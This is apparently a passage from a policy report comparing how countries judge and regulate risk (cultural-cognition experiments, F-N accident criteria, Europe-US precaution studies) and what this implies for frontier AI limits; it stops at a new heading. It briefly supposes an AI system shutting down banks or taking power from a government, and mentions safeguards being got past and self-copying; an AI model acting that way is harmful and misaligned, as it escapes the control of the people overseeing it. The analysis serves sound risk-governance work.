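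The theory has not predicted individual fears very well. Claire Marris, Ian Langford and Timothy O'Riordan tested it on 129 residents of Norwich in England in 1998. Each outlook was associated with concern about roughly the kinds of risk the theory predicts, but the correlations were very low, and characteristics of the risks, such as dread, explained much more. Only 32 per cent of the residents fitted clearly into one of the four types. In Sjöberg's studies, outlooks explained about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

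Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed a version called cultural cognition, which concerns how people handle evidence. In 2009 they published an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which most Americans knew almost nothing about. People who received no information had similar views whatever their outlook. Among those who read a short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits, people who favoured free markets and clear ranks became more positive, while people who favoured equality and collective action became more negative.

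This makes it less likely that evidence will settle disagreements about R. Even after joint tests, a country's citizens may interpret the results according to what they already think of the companies or governments that ran the tests. It would help if people with different outlooks chose the testers together. However, Kahan's experiment tested members of the American public who read a few paragraphs, and two governments with expert staff may respond to evidence differently.

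### From €20 gambles to frontier AI

The small stakes in these experiments make it harder to apply the results to AI than the use of student samples does. Student samples are a smaller problem than they seem, at least for the finding about poorer countries, because rural Ethiopians behaved much like Ethiopian students. But nobody in these experiments could lose much. Weber and Hsee's investments were imaginary, and l'Haridon and Vieider gave students the money before asking them to risk it. A person who would happily gamble €20 may be very careful with their life savings, and even more careful with other people's lives.

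Such gambles predict behaviour poorly even for ordinary decisions. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, describe the link between measured risk preferences and behaviour outside the laboratory as weak and mixed. One reason may be that standard measures ignore whether a gamble's rare, large outcome is a gain or a loss. Suppose one gamble has a 90 per cent chance of gaining €1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing €9, while another has a 90 per cent chance of losing €1 and a 10 per cent chance of gaining €9. Both average zero, and their outcomes are equally spread out, but many people would refuse the first and accept the second because they particularly dislike a small chance of a large loss. Frontier AI may offer frequent benefits and a small chance of disaster, so this dislike could matter more than people's general willingness to take risks. None of the large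 cross-country studies measured it separately.

The students also chose their gambles, and the results affected only them. When a government permits a powerful model, it exposes millions of people, some of them abroad, to a risk they never agreed to. If Starr was even roughly right about imposed risks, people who enjoy betting may still demand very strict limits on AI.

The cushion hypothesis does not apply to an AI catastrophe either, because relatives could do little to help each other after a disaster that struck the whole family at once. They could support someone who loses a job to AI, which might make job losses less frightening in countries with strong families. On this theory, people in those countries could be relaxed about diffuse harm from AI and still worry as much as anyone else about catastrophic harm.

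Known odds are the hardest experimental condition to reproduce. Participants were told the probability of loss, while experts on frontier AI disagree enormously about it. The ambiguity experiment comes closest to this uncertainty, but even there the students knew that each urn held eight balls numbered between 1 and 8. Individual students' answers were also very erratic, although country averages showed clearer patterns.

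Risk attitudes vary more within countries than between them. Of the findings here, this is the most likely to hold for AI, because it appears in gambles, general surveys and polls about AI itself. Negotiators should therefore be wary of national stereotypes. In Hsee and Weber's early work, American and Chinese students made their own choices and predicted each other's, and both groups wrongly expected the Americans to take more risks.

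## How countries' accident limits treat large disasters and scattered deaths

Some governments have set limits on how often an accident may kill ten people, and how much rarer an accident that kills a thousand must be. The limits apply to chemical plants and unstable hillsides, where officials have to decide whether people may live nearby. They reflect officials' decisions about deaths rather than students' choices about €20 gambles. They also show whether a country treats deaths in one disaster as worse than the same number scattered over many small accidents.

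Safety engineers limit both individual and societal risk. A limit on individual risk protects each person separately. For a newly built house near a Dutch chemical plant, for example, someone who never left the house must have less than a one-in-a-million chance each year of being killed by an accident at the plant. A limit on societal risk concerns how many people die in total or in a single accident. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a car that has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 people own the car, it kills about one person a century. If 10 million own it, it kills about 100 people a year, although no owner is in more danger.

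### How the F-N criterion works

Most numerical limits on large accidents have the same form:

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill anyone, and the exponent a determines how fast the limit tightens as accidents get bigger. The frequency allowed for accidents that kill 100 or more people is a tenth of that for accidents that kill ten or more if a = 1, and a hundredth if a = 2.

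Engineers usually call a = 1 risk neutral and a = 2 risk averse, or in our terms catastrophe averse. To see why, take a plant with only one possible accident, which would kill n people. If the accident is as frequent as the limit allows, the plant causes an average of n × C / nᵃ deaths a year. This equals C when a = 1, however large the accident, and C / n when a = 2. With a = 2, a plant whose accident would kill 100 people may therefore cause only a hundredth as many deaths on average as a plant whose accident would kill one, so each death in the larger accident counts 100 times as much.

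Duijm (2009), in *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, found general reasons for an exponent above one but none for exactly two. One Dutch route to the number begins with a decision about how to measure danger. A technical committee on flood defences proposed a national limit on

E + k × σ

E is the average number of deaths a year, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly total varies around that average. The committee proposed k = 3. Suppose one installation has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100. E is 0.01 for both, but σ is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so E + kσ is about 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second. For a rare accident that kills n people with frequency f, σ is roughly n × √f, so capping σ also caps n² × f, which produces the exponent of two. Someone who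 saw no reason to penalise variation would set k to zero, leaving only a limit on average deaths.

### Four limits compared

The British figure comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers had decided that the danger was just tolerable once the companies had made improvements.

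That gives only one point on a graph. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, extended it to a line by assuming an exponent of one. The British limit is therefore 0.01 / N, since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch limit is 0.001 / N². The table adds limits for Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and for landslides in Hong Kong.

| | Limit | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
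|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.01 / N | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong (landslides) | 0.001 / N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flanders | 0.01 / N² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | 0.001 / N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than the British one at ten deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000. The difference in C accounts for a factor of ten at every size, and the difference in exponents accounts for the rest. Hong Kong and Flanders have the same limit at ten deaths, but at 1,000 deaths the Flemish limit is 100 times stricter. Two governments that discussed only small accidents could therefore believe they agreed.

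France and Norway don't fit neatly into the table. French officials sort possible accidents into classes of frequency and seriousness and look up each combination in a grid. Duijm calculated that the boundary for refusing a plant has a slope of one for smaller accidents and two for the largest, so French officials are catastrophe averse only about the largest accidents. In Norway, offshore oil companies set their own criteria. Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* that one criterion the companies have used to protect the public is the same as the British line.

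The numbers are also less binding than they look. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and its withdrawn guidance told inspectors not to force companies to reduce a risk that was purely societal. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, explains that the Dutch line was an orientation value with no hard legal force. A local authority could approve a plant on either side of the line but had to give reasons in both cases.

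A new Dutch planning law has since replaced this test with zones where people need protection from fire, explosion or poisonous gas, according to NIPV's *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. Authorities must still consider the chance that ten or more people will die, but the law no longer prescribes the F-N calculation. At least one province, Zuid-Holland, wanted to keep the old orientation value, and its *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* includes it in the province's own policy rules. So the 10,000-fold difference between Britain and the Netherlands was always between two guidelines.

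### Hong Kong's landslides and a Chinese proposal

Hong Kong has many tall buildings below steep hillsides, and its engineers were among the first to calculate landslide risk in this way. They adapted HSE's method in the late 1990s. The Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques* (2025) still describes the criteria as interim, to be finalised after a trial period that has now lasted about a quarter of a century. The criteria have two versions, and the office prefers the one in which no landslide risk is too small to consider reducing. Both versions have a separate region for the largest disasters, which require intense scrutiny.

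The Hong Kong limit applies to a stretch of about 500 metres where buildings meet hazardous slopes, while the British and Dutch limits apply to a whole industrial site. A city with 100 such stretches, each exactly at the limit, would have deadly landslides at 100 times the frequency given in the table. It is therefore safer to compare the limits' exponents than their absolute levels.

In 2007, Song and colleagues proposed landslide criteria for China that resemble Hong Kong's. The Chinese government has not adopted them, according to *A review of landslide acceptable risk and tolerable risk* (Sim, Lee and Wong, 2022). The proposal is evidence of what some engineers consider reasonable, but it is weak evidence of the attitudes of Chinese officials or the Chinese public.

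Different countries may also have similar limits only because their engineers used the same reports. North Vancouver in Canada adopted Hong Kong's limits on individual risk after a fatal landslide in 2005. The Canadian town of Canmore used Hong Kong's criteria after a flood in 2013, and experts in Australia and New Zealand have borrowed them too. Canadian engineers consulted the public and concluded that local values were similar to Hong Kong's, but the consultation started from a limit that others had already set.

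A country's budget also affects how much risk it tolerates. Sim and colleagues describe a scale on which Japan spends heavily to prevent landslides and tolerates very little risk, while Jamaica tolerates a great deal in its Blue Mountains because it can't afford the engineering. Jamaicans may dislike landslides just as much as the Japanese do, so a high limit, or no limit, can reflect a small budget rather than a relaxed attitude to risk.

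### Germany's limits without frequencies

German planners keep homes away from dangerous chemicals without estimating how often accidents happen. Under guidelines from 2005, if they know little about a planned plant, they use a set distance for each substance: 200 metres for propane, 500 for ammonia, 900 for hydrogen sulphide and 1,500 for chlorine. Each distance is how far the harm would be expected to reach if the substance leaked through a hole of 490 square millimetres in ordinary weather.

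The guidelines leave out larger accidents, such as the collapse of a whole tank. They therefore give a German town firm protection against a moderate leak, however unlikely, but no separate protection against a much bigger one. We can't assign Germany a value of a, because its planners have never said how rare a disaster must be.

Germany's refusal to calculate the odds for one hazard does not reflect a general dislike of probabilities, because German railway engineers are expected to use them. Knochenhauer and colleagues describe a rule based on the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the healthiest age group, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year. A railway may add no more than 5 per cent to that rate, or 1 death in 100,000 a year.

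### How British and Dutch practice came out alike

In *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), the Dutch risk scientist Ben Ale compared the two best-known systems, those of Britain and the Netherlands. He found that their criteria differed, as did the legal meaning of those criteria, but that land use around hazardous sites and the actual levels of risk were similar.

British companies must keep reducing a risk, even when it is already below the limit, until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They can stop only when the next safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. A plant under a loose limit with this duty can therefore be safer than one under a strict limit without it. Suppose a measure would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 30 years, or 0.3 in all. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the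 measure worth about £500,000. The guidance also mentions a suggestion that companies near the limit should pay up to ten times the benefit, in which case the company would have to spend up to £5 million.

British planning advice further narrows the gap between the two countries. Britain tolerates an individual risk to the public of up to 1 in 10,000 a year, 100 times the Dutch legal limit for homes. But Duijm reports that HSE advised against new housing that would expose more than 75 people to a risk above 1 in a million, or more than 25 people to a risk above 1 in 100,000. Officials in both countries would therefore object to housing for 200 people where the risk was 2 in a million. The Dutch rule would also forbid a few houses for 20 people there, but HSE would not oppose them.

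HSE says its upper limits rarely matter because most British industries keep risks well below them. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, far below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Two countries can therefore argue for years about a limit even though very few of their companies come near it.

Ale compared Britain and the Netherlands, two rich neighbours with long experience of chemical plants, so we shouldn't expect practice to converge everywhere. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, still found large differences between countries and regions in how they judge acceptable risk. British and Dutch results converged through decades of ordinary practice, which no country has with frontier AI.

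### Are people catastrophe averse?

According to TU Delft, the exponent is two because the public particularly dislikes accidents with many deaths. Researchers who have asked people directly have found little evidence of this dislike.

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed the early studies and concluded that the evidence didn't justify basing public decisions on any formula that uses only the number of deaths. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found that people valued preventing a death on the London Underground about 50 per cent more than preventing one on the roads. The difference had more to do with passengers' lack of control than with the possibility that many people would die at once.

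Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed research from several fields in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017) and also found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. But we can't tell from any of this work whether the Dutch public is more catastrophe averse than the British public, which would require asking both the same question. The difference between a = 1 and a = 2 is between two groups of experts and officials, and we don't know whether their publics differ in the same way.

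Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, offers an example that helps explain why people may not prefer scattered deaths. In each of three situations, 1,000 people are in danger and one death is expected:

- A: each person separately has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying.
- B: there is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone has a 1-in-100 chance of dying, and otherwise nobody is in danger.
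- C: there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies.

Each person has the same chance of survival in all three. The chance that at least one person dies is about 63 per cent in A, 10 per cent in B and 0.1 per cent in C. Someone who mainly hopes that nobody will die should prefer C, while someone who dreads the loss of a whole community should prefer A.

Linnerooth-Buyer also distinguishes dislike of a large death toll from dislike of a shared fate. In A, each person in effect tosses their own coin, while in C a single toss decides for everyone. People may object to C because they have no say in the toss, however many people die. This fits the findings from the London Underground. An F-N criterion would not capture this objection because it counts only deaths.

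### Should every death count equally?

The argument for a = 1 is that a death is no less bad because it happens alone. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought that public officials have a moral duty "to save as many lives as possible". Suppose a safety authority has enough money to prevent either an average of one death a year in accidents that kill 100 people or 90 deaths a year in accidents that kill one. With a = 2, each death in the larger accidents counts 100 times as much, so the authority would prevent the one death, and 89 more people would die every year than if it had prevented the 90.

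Defenders of catastrophe aversion reply that a large accident does harm beyond the deaths. Duijm mentions that it can overwhelm hospitals and rescue services, so people die who would have survived a smaller accident. It can also destroy a village or a workforce that would have coped with one death at a time. On this view, the weight should be close to one for accidents that kill up to about five people, because emergency services can handle them, and should perhaps rise more steeply above 500 to 1,000 deaths.

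This reply justifies some extra weight, but probably not as much as a = 2 implies. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj values a single death at 7 million Swiss francs and calculates that, with a = 2, an accident that killed 1,000 people would have to do nearly 7 trillion francs of indirect damage, in addition to 7 billion for the deaths. He puts the world's yearly output at less than 100 trillion. He recommends estimating the indirect damage and adding it to the total, instead of leaving it implicit in an exponent.

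Indirect damage doesn't depend only on the number of deaths. Slovic and his colleagues argued that an accident also acts as a signal. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can frighten people about everything similar. No F-N criterion would have counted the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, because it killed nobody at the time, but it did enormous damage to the American nuclear industry.

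British officials have moved towards Høj's position. They no longer build catastrophe aversion into a formula, but they still allow for some of it as a matter of judgement. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE said that research had cast doubt on using such a formula, and it preferred to judge sites by their expected deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* also quotes advice that decisions about how much a company should spend on safety should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

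Even people who want to give disasters extra weight may object to using F-N criteria for it. In 1997, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed that these criteria can give inconsistent verdicts. Take the British line and a plant with four possible accidents:

| Deaths | Frequency per year | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 0.009 |
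| 1,000 | 0.000009 | 0.009 |

The plant passes at every value of N, and it kills an average of 0.036 people a year. A second plant has only one possible accident, which would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly frequency of 0.000011. It fails because the limit for 1,000 deaths is 0.00001, even though it kills an average of only 0.011 people a year. The regulator would approve the plant that kills more than three times as many people on average and is almost as likely to kill 1,000 at once. Høj calculates that two plants that only just pass can differ in expected deaths by a factor of 7.5.

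### Why these limits can't simply be extended to AI

A government might still want to put frontier AI on the same graph as a chemical plant and apply its existing line. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how often AI accidents would happen. For a chemical plant, engineers estimate the frequency of accidents by multiplying. If a tank leaks once in 1,000 years, the shut-off valve fails one time in 100 and the wind blows towards the town one time in ten, gas will reach the town about once in a million years. The failure rates come from experience with many similar tanks and valves, and the multiplication works only if the events are independent.

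AI developers have no comparable record of disasters, and their safeguards may not fail independently. Someone who gets past one safeguard will try to get past the next, and the same trick may work on both. Testing can't replace the missing record either, because a limit of one failure in a billion would require about 3 billion clean tests, by the same arithmetic as for the red line on self-copying.

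Even for chemical plants, different methods produce very different risk estimates. According to Duijm, Dutch officials decided that comparable results mattered more than results that were correct in absolute terms, and from 2008 they required every company to use the same software. A numerical limit can serve as a common standard if everyone calculates risk the same way. Two countries that set the same number for AI but used different methods would not have the same limit.

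They would also have to agree on what the limit applies to. TU Delft shows that the Dutch value of C fits the flood committee's national formula if there are 1,000 similar sites. With 4,000 sites, C would have to fall to a quarter of that value to keep the national risk the same. For AI, the equivalent of a site could be a model, a company or each product that uses the model. If the limit applied to each model, a developer could release ten models, each at the limit, and create ten times the risk permitted for one.

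The F-N criteria also leave out most of the harms that people fear from AI. Duijm found that every quantitative criterion in his comparison was based on deaths, and that none of the countries using them had a numerical limit for environmental damage. If an AI system shut down a country's banks or took power away from its government, it might kill nobody, and N would then be 0.

Diffuse harm would be just as hard to place on the graph. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same AI system to recommend drug doses, and a hidden fault kills one patient in each. An inspector who treated each death as a separate accident would record 10,000 accidents with N = 1, while one who looked at the common cause would record one accident with N = 10,000. The choice matters less with a = 1, since the average number of deaths is the same either way, but with a = 2 it could decide whether the system is legal. The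 fault resembles Linnerooth-Buyer's situation B, where people die separately but share the same bad luck.

The formula was not designed for human extinction. With N = 8 billion, the British line would allow extinction about once in 800 billion years, and the Dutch line about once in 6.4 × 10²² years. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so no evidence could show whether a technology met either limit. A count of deaths also ignores everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and the fact that nobody would be left to recover.

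A simpler way to deal with extreme outcomes is to set a cut-off, a number of deaths above which no frequency is acceptable. TU Delft notes that an F-N criterion can include one, and HSE likewise believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. For AI, though, a cut-off at extinction would raise the same problem as a red line, because regulators would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

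Germany's method may be easier to adapt because it doesn't require estimates of how often accidents happen. Regulators could choose a few specific accidents, such as a model helping a small group make a nerve agent, and require safeguards strong enough to prevent each one. Capability thresholds for frontier AI already work partly this way. But German planners leave out the collapse of the whole tank, so regulators who copied them would have to make sure their list included the AI disasters people fear most.

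## Whether some countries regulate with more precaution than others

A country that is strict about chemical plants and landslides may be relaxed about food or cars. Many people nevertheless believe that Europeans are generally cautious about new technology, while Americans try it first and deal with any damage later. Wiener (2014) collected examples of this belief, including a 2004 article in The Economist that described Europe as "fairly risk-averse" and America as having "a strong risk-taking culture". In 1999 Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved a risk, while Europeans refuse to authorise it if there is a chance of one.

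If Lamy was right, we should expect Europe to be stricter than the United States about AI too, and to stay that way.

### Weak and strong precaution

Lamy was describing a strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a danger before anyone has proved that it is real. One scholar has counted 19 versions. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, reduce them to three, which run from weak to strong:

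- Uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. A government may restrict a product without full proof of harm.
- Uncertainty justifies action. If an activity threatens harm, the government should take precautions even though scientists have not fully established cause and effect.
- Uncertainty shifts the burden of proof. The government must forbid the activity until whoever proposes it shows that the risk is zero or acceptable.

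If a new pesticide might kill bees, the weak version of the precautionary principle lets a minister restrict it or leave it alone. The middle version requires the minister to act, for example by limiting when farmers spray. The strong version keeps the pesticide off the market until its maker shows that it is safe for bees.

Almost any government can accept the weak version, since regulators never have complete certainty. The strong version, taken literally, defeats itself because bans also carry uncertain risks. A ban on the insecticide DDT, for example, may protect wildlife but allow malaria to spread, so supporters of the ban would first have to prove that it was safe.

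EU governments wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 as a basis for environmental policy, while the United States has never adopted it as a general rule. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before it could regulate. But when the European Commission explained its approach in 2000, it started from the weak version of the principle and added that precautions should be proportionate and take costs into account. Wiener and Rogers found this approach similar to the American guidelines of 1993. We have to look at the rules themselves to find out whether Europe is stricter.

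### A hundred risks drawn at random

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, by Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), is the most careful attempt to compare precaution in the two places. They searched English-language publications, mostly academic studies of how people perceive risk, and found 403 lists of risks with 11,992 entries in total. They removed entries from other regions and some that were too vague to study, then merged duplicates such as "policework" and "being a policeman". They drew 100 at random from the 2,878 different risks that remained.

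*The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), which summarises a later book from the same project, lists smog and nuclear weapons tests in the sample alongside snowboarding, jewellery, carpets and sake. This odd mixture is reassuring because items like carpets are unlikely to have been chosen to make a point about national character.

Two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules for each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. The scores therefore depend on how early each side regulated as well as how strictly. If Europe restricted a chemical in 1980 and the United States adopted the same limit in 1990, the chemical would score +1 for ten years and 0 for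 the other 25, an average of about 0.29.

The average across all the risks and years was −0.02, or 0.04 when the researchers gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

After about 1990 the balance moved slightly towards Europe. Between the first five years and the last five, the average rose by 0.06 with the confidence weights and 0.12 without them. A switch from stricter American rules to stricter European ones for three to six of the 100 risks would alone have produced the same rise. The shift may be due to chance. The unweighted change between 1989 and 2004 was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and the weighted change was not significant even at that level.

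The averages conceal a lot of movement in both directions:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or followed another complex pattern | 12 |

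The study has several weaknesses. The researchers found no rules at all for 12 of the 33 "equal" risks. They worked in the United States and could find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which may have made early Europe look laxer than it was. They compared written rules without checking whether anyone enforced them. They also gave every risk the same weight, so snowboarding counted as much as smog, and they counted a slightly tighter limit as much as a total ban.

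### How famous cases create a national character

A rule is more likely to become famous if it blocks another country's exports. Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef led to a long dispute at the World Trade Organization, and newspapers covered it. The researchers found that Europe and the United States had been equally strict about oil refineries for 35 years, but few journalists would report that.

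A journalist could show Europe becoming more cautious by citing four of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe, and readers who already believe in a cautious Europe would find the examples convincing. A rival could support the opposite conclusion with four of the 14 that moved the other way. Limiting the examples to one subject doesn't solve the problem, because the sample's nine food and agriculture risks followed seven different patterns.

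### Vogel's case for a reversal

The political scientist David Vogel thinks the famous cases reflect a real change. In *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), a summary of his book on the subject, he argues that American rules were usually stricter between 1960 and 1990, for example on pesticides, car exhaust, new medicines and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He argues that European rules have usually been stricter since about 1990, and in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) he called America a "regulatory laggard". The EU has banned antibiotics in animal feed, restricted genetically modified crops and adopted a comprehensive law on chemical safety. It also banned BPA, a chemical used in plastics, from baby bottles while American regulators still allowed it.

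In The Regulatory Review, Vogel gives three reasons for the difference. First, since 1990 Europeans have more often demanded action against new dangers, while Americans have been more satisfied with existing rules. Second, Republicans turned against new environmental rules while right-wing parties in Europe often kept supporting them, and EU leaders tied the growth of the single market to higher standards. Third, American officials increasingly had to produce a formal risk assessment before they could regulate, which guards against needless rules. European officials worried more about missing a real danger, after several failures that people blamed on lax regulation.

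LSE's *Book Review* (2012) found Vogel's account of air pollution less tidy than his account of food. The reviewer thought Vogel underplayed business lobbies and did not explain why Republicans and Democrats had drifted apart.

Hammitt's team objected that Vogel never checked whether his examples were typical (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013, *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*). Vogel answered that he was writing only about important health and safety risks that businesses cause. The team then judged that businesses cause at least 80 of the 100 risks in its sample, and found that only five of those 80 had shifted fully from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The team also disputed Vogel's dates. American presidents began to require cost-benefit analysis at least a decade before 1990, and the EU introduced a similar system in the early 2000s, so these requirements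 can't explain why European rules became stricter than American ones around 1990.

These are good objections to the claim of a wholesale reversal, but counting only complete switches is a little unfair to Vogel, because other risks moved part of the way. Another seven went from stricter American rules to equally strict rules, and nine went from equally strict rules to stricter European ones.

Vogel also suggested that the shift would look larger if important risks counted for more. Wiener and colleagues call this "highly implausible", partly because the United States has been stricter about tobacco and fine soot, which are among the deadliest risks. The arithmetic makes Vogel's suggestion more plausible than they allow. A risk moves one step when it goes between stricter rules on one side and equality, and two steps when it goes from stricter rules on one side to stricter rules on the other.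 The 21 risks that moved towards Europe took 26 steps, and the 14 that moved towards the United States took 15. Across all 100 risks, that is a net movement of 11 steps towards Europe, or an average of 0.11 per risk. If each of the 21 counted three times as much as any other risk, the weighted average would be 0.44. Neither side had worked out what the weights should be, so this question remains open.

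Vogel and his critics both reject the idea of fixed national attitudes to risk, and this matters more here than who is right. Vogel argues that Europe and America swapped places as the more cautious regulator within a generation, which an inherited American love of risk can't explain. His critics argue that the two never differed much.

### Crops, blood and diesel

Vogel and his critics agree that Europe has been stricter about genetically modified crops. According to *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a study by IRGC, a risk research centre in Lausanne, American farmers grew modified varieties in about 90 per cent of their maize, cotton and soya fields in 2014. By 2015 the EU had approved only one modified crop for its farmers to grow. American regulators decided in 1992 to treat modified food as safe unless it differed significantly from ordinary food. The EU required approval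 for each crop, and from 2015 its members could forbid farmers to grow even approved crops.

The Americans were stricter about blood donation. Mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, spread through British herds in the 1980s, and in 1996 the British government reported a new human form that probably came from eating infected beef. Nobody had documented a case of transmission by blood transfusion when, in August 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996. The FDA called the rule precautionary. In 2002 it reduced the limit to three months, although hospitals were already short of blood and it expected the tighter rule to exclude about 5 per cent of donors.

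France announced in February 2000 that it would not follow the American rule because it could not spare the blood, though it and several other European countries later adopted limits of their own. Britain could hardly have copied the rule, since it would have had to reject nearly all its donors. British officials might have feared infected blood as much as the Americans did and still have refused the ban, because it would have killed patients who needed transfusions. The formula V − b × R leaves out this case, in which refusing a risk does serious harm of its own.

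American and European car regulators each took precautions against one danger and accepted more of another, so it isn't clear which side was more cautious. The Americans were stricter about soot and nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, while the Europeans did more to limit carbon dioxide. Diesel engines tend to produce less carbon dioxide than petrol engines but more soot. Fabry and Garbasso report that by 2010 more than half of new cars in the EU were diesels, compared with about 1 per cent in the United States.

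### Why strict rules are poor evidence of public fear

Nuclear power is a fairly direct test of whether rules follow public attitudes. Surveys found that Europeans and Americans feared it about equally, according to Wiener and Rogers. Yet American companies stopped ordering new reactors after 1980, while some European countries kept building them.

Courts may partly explain why a country's rules don't always match its fears. Americans can usually sue a company that harms them, which makes strict rules in advance less necessary. Blood banks are an exception because almost every American state protects them from such lawsuits, which may be why the FDA was so strict about blood. Courts also affect which treaties governments are willing to sign. American negotiators may resist precautionary language because American judges are likely to enforce it, while European negotiators may sign more readily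 because they expect their own courts to be more lenient.

Commercial interests also affect how countries regulate. In 1990 the EU temporarily banned a hormone that makes cows give more milk, although its veterinary committee had found no danger to people. Officials had doubts about the effects on cows, but they also feared that the hormone would ruin small dairy farms, and Europe already had more milk than it could sell. The American government also had mixed motives when it backed an international phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since American companies were ahead in making the substitutes.

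After a disaster, a government that was lax in one decade can become extremely strict in the next. British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe. In 1997, after people had begun to die, they banned the sale of beef on the bone, such as T-bone steaks and ribs. Their own scientists estimated that eating it carried a 5 per cent chance of causing one extra human case a year nationwide. That is an annual risk of about one in a billion per person, a thousandth of the level at which British officials start to object to new housing near chemical plants. Some butchers defied the ban, and one hotelier served "prohibition" dinners of beef on the bone.

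None of these explanations works everywhere. France was not especially strict about mad cow disease in blood at first, even though its courts had convicted officials who failed to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Public fears probably play some part. Weber and Ancker (2010), in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, think that governments may respond when voters' perceptions of risk change, but they conclude that researchers have not yet shown how this leads to different rules in the United States and Europe.

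### What the record implies for AI

For Europe and the United States, the record gives little support to the idea that Europe's AI law, American resistance to regulation and Chinese state control reflect national character. The two differed at some point on 67 of the 100 risks, and the same side was stricter throughout on only 20. The sample ends in 2004 and includes nothing on AI, so we can't use it to predict which side will be stricter about AI in ten years. But it suggests that which side is stricter today is a poor guide to which will be stricter later. In June 2026 the US government withheld a powerful model from foreigners, and European leaders asked for it.

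None of these studies offers comparable scores for China, Japan or India. Hammitt and colleagues discarded the 887 entries on their lists that concerned other regions, and psychologists' surveys in Hong Kong and Japan measure public fears rather than regulation. There are individual cases, such as Japan's suspension of American beef imports in 2003 after a single infected cow was found in the United States. Concluding from this that Japan is generally cautious would repeat the mistake that people have made about Europe, with even less evidence.

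Asian countries may also borrow their rules. Vogel notes that many countries now model their rules on the EU's, partly because the EU market is so large. If China or India adopted a European standard for AI, its officials might just want their companies to be able to sell in Europe. A government that is relaxed about AI now could also become very strict after one accident at home, as Britain did about beef.

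## Where developers and regulators set the limits for frontier AI

Aviation and chemical plant regulators limit how often accidents may happen. In the United States, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

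Developers of frontier AI usually set capability thresholds instead, such as the ability to help a beginner make a nerve agent.

### How ability stands in for risk

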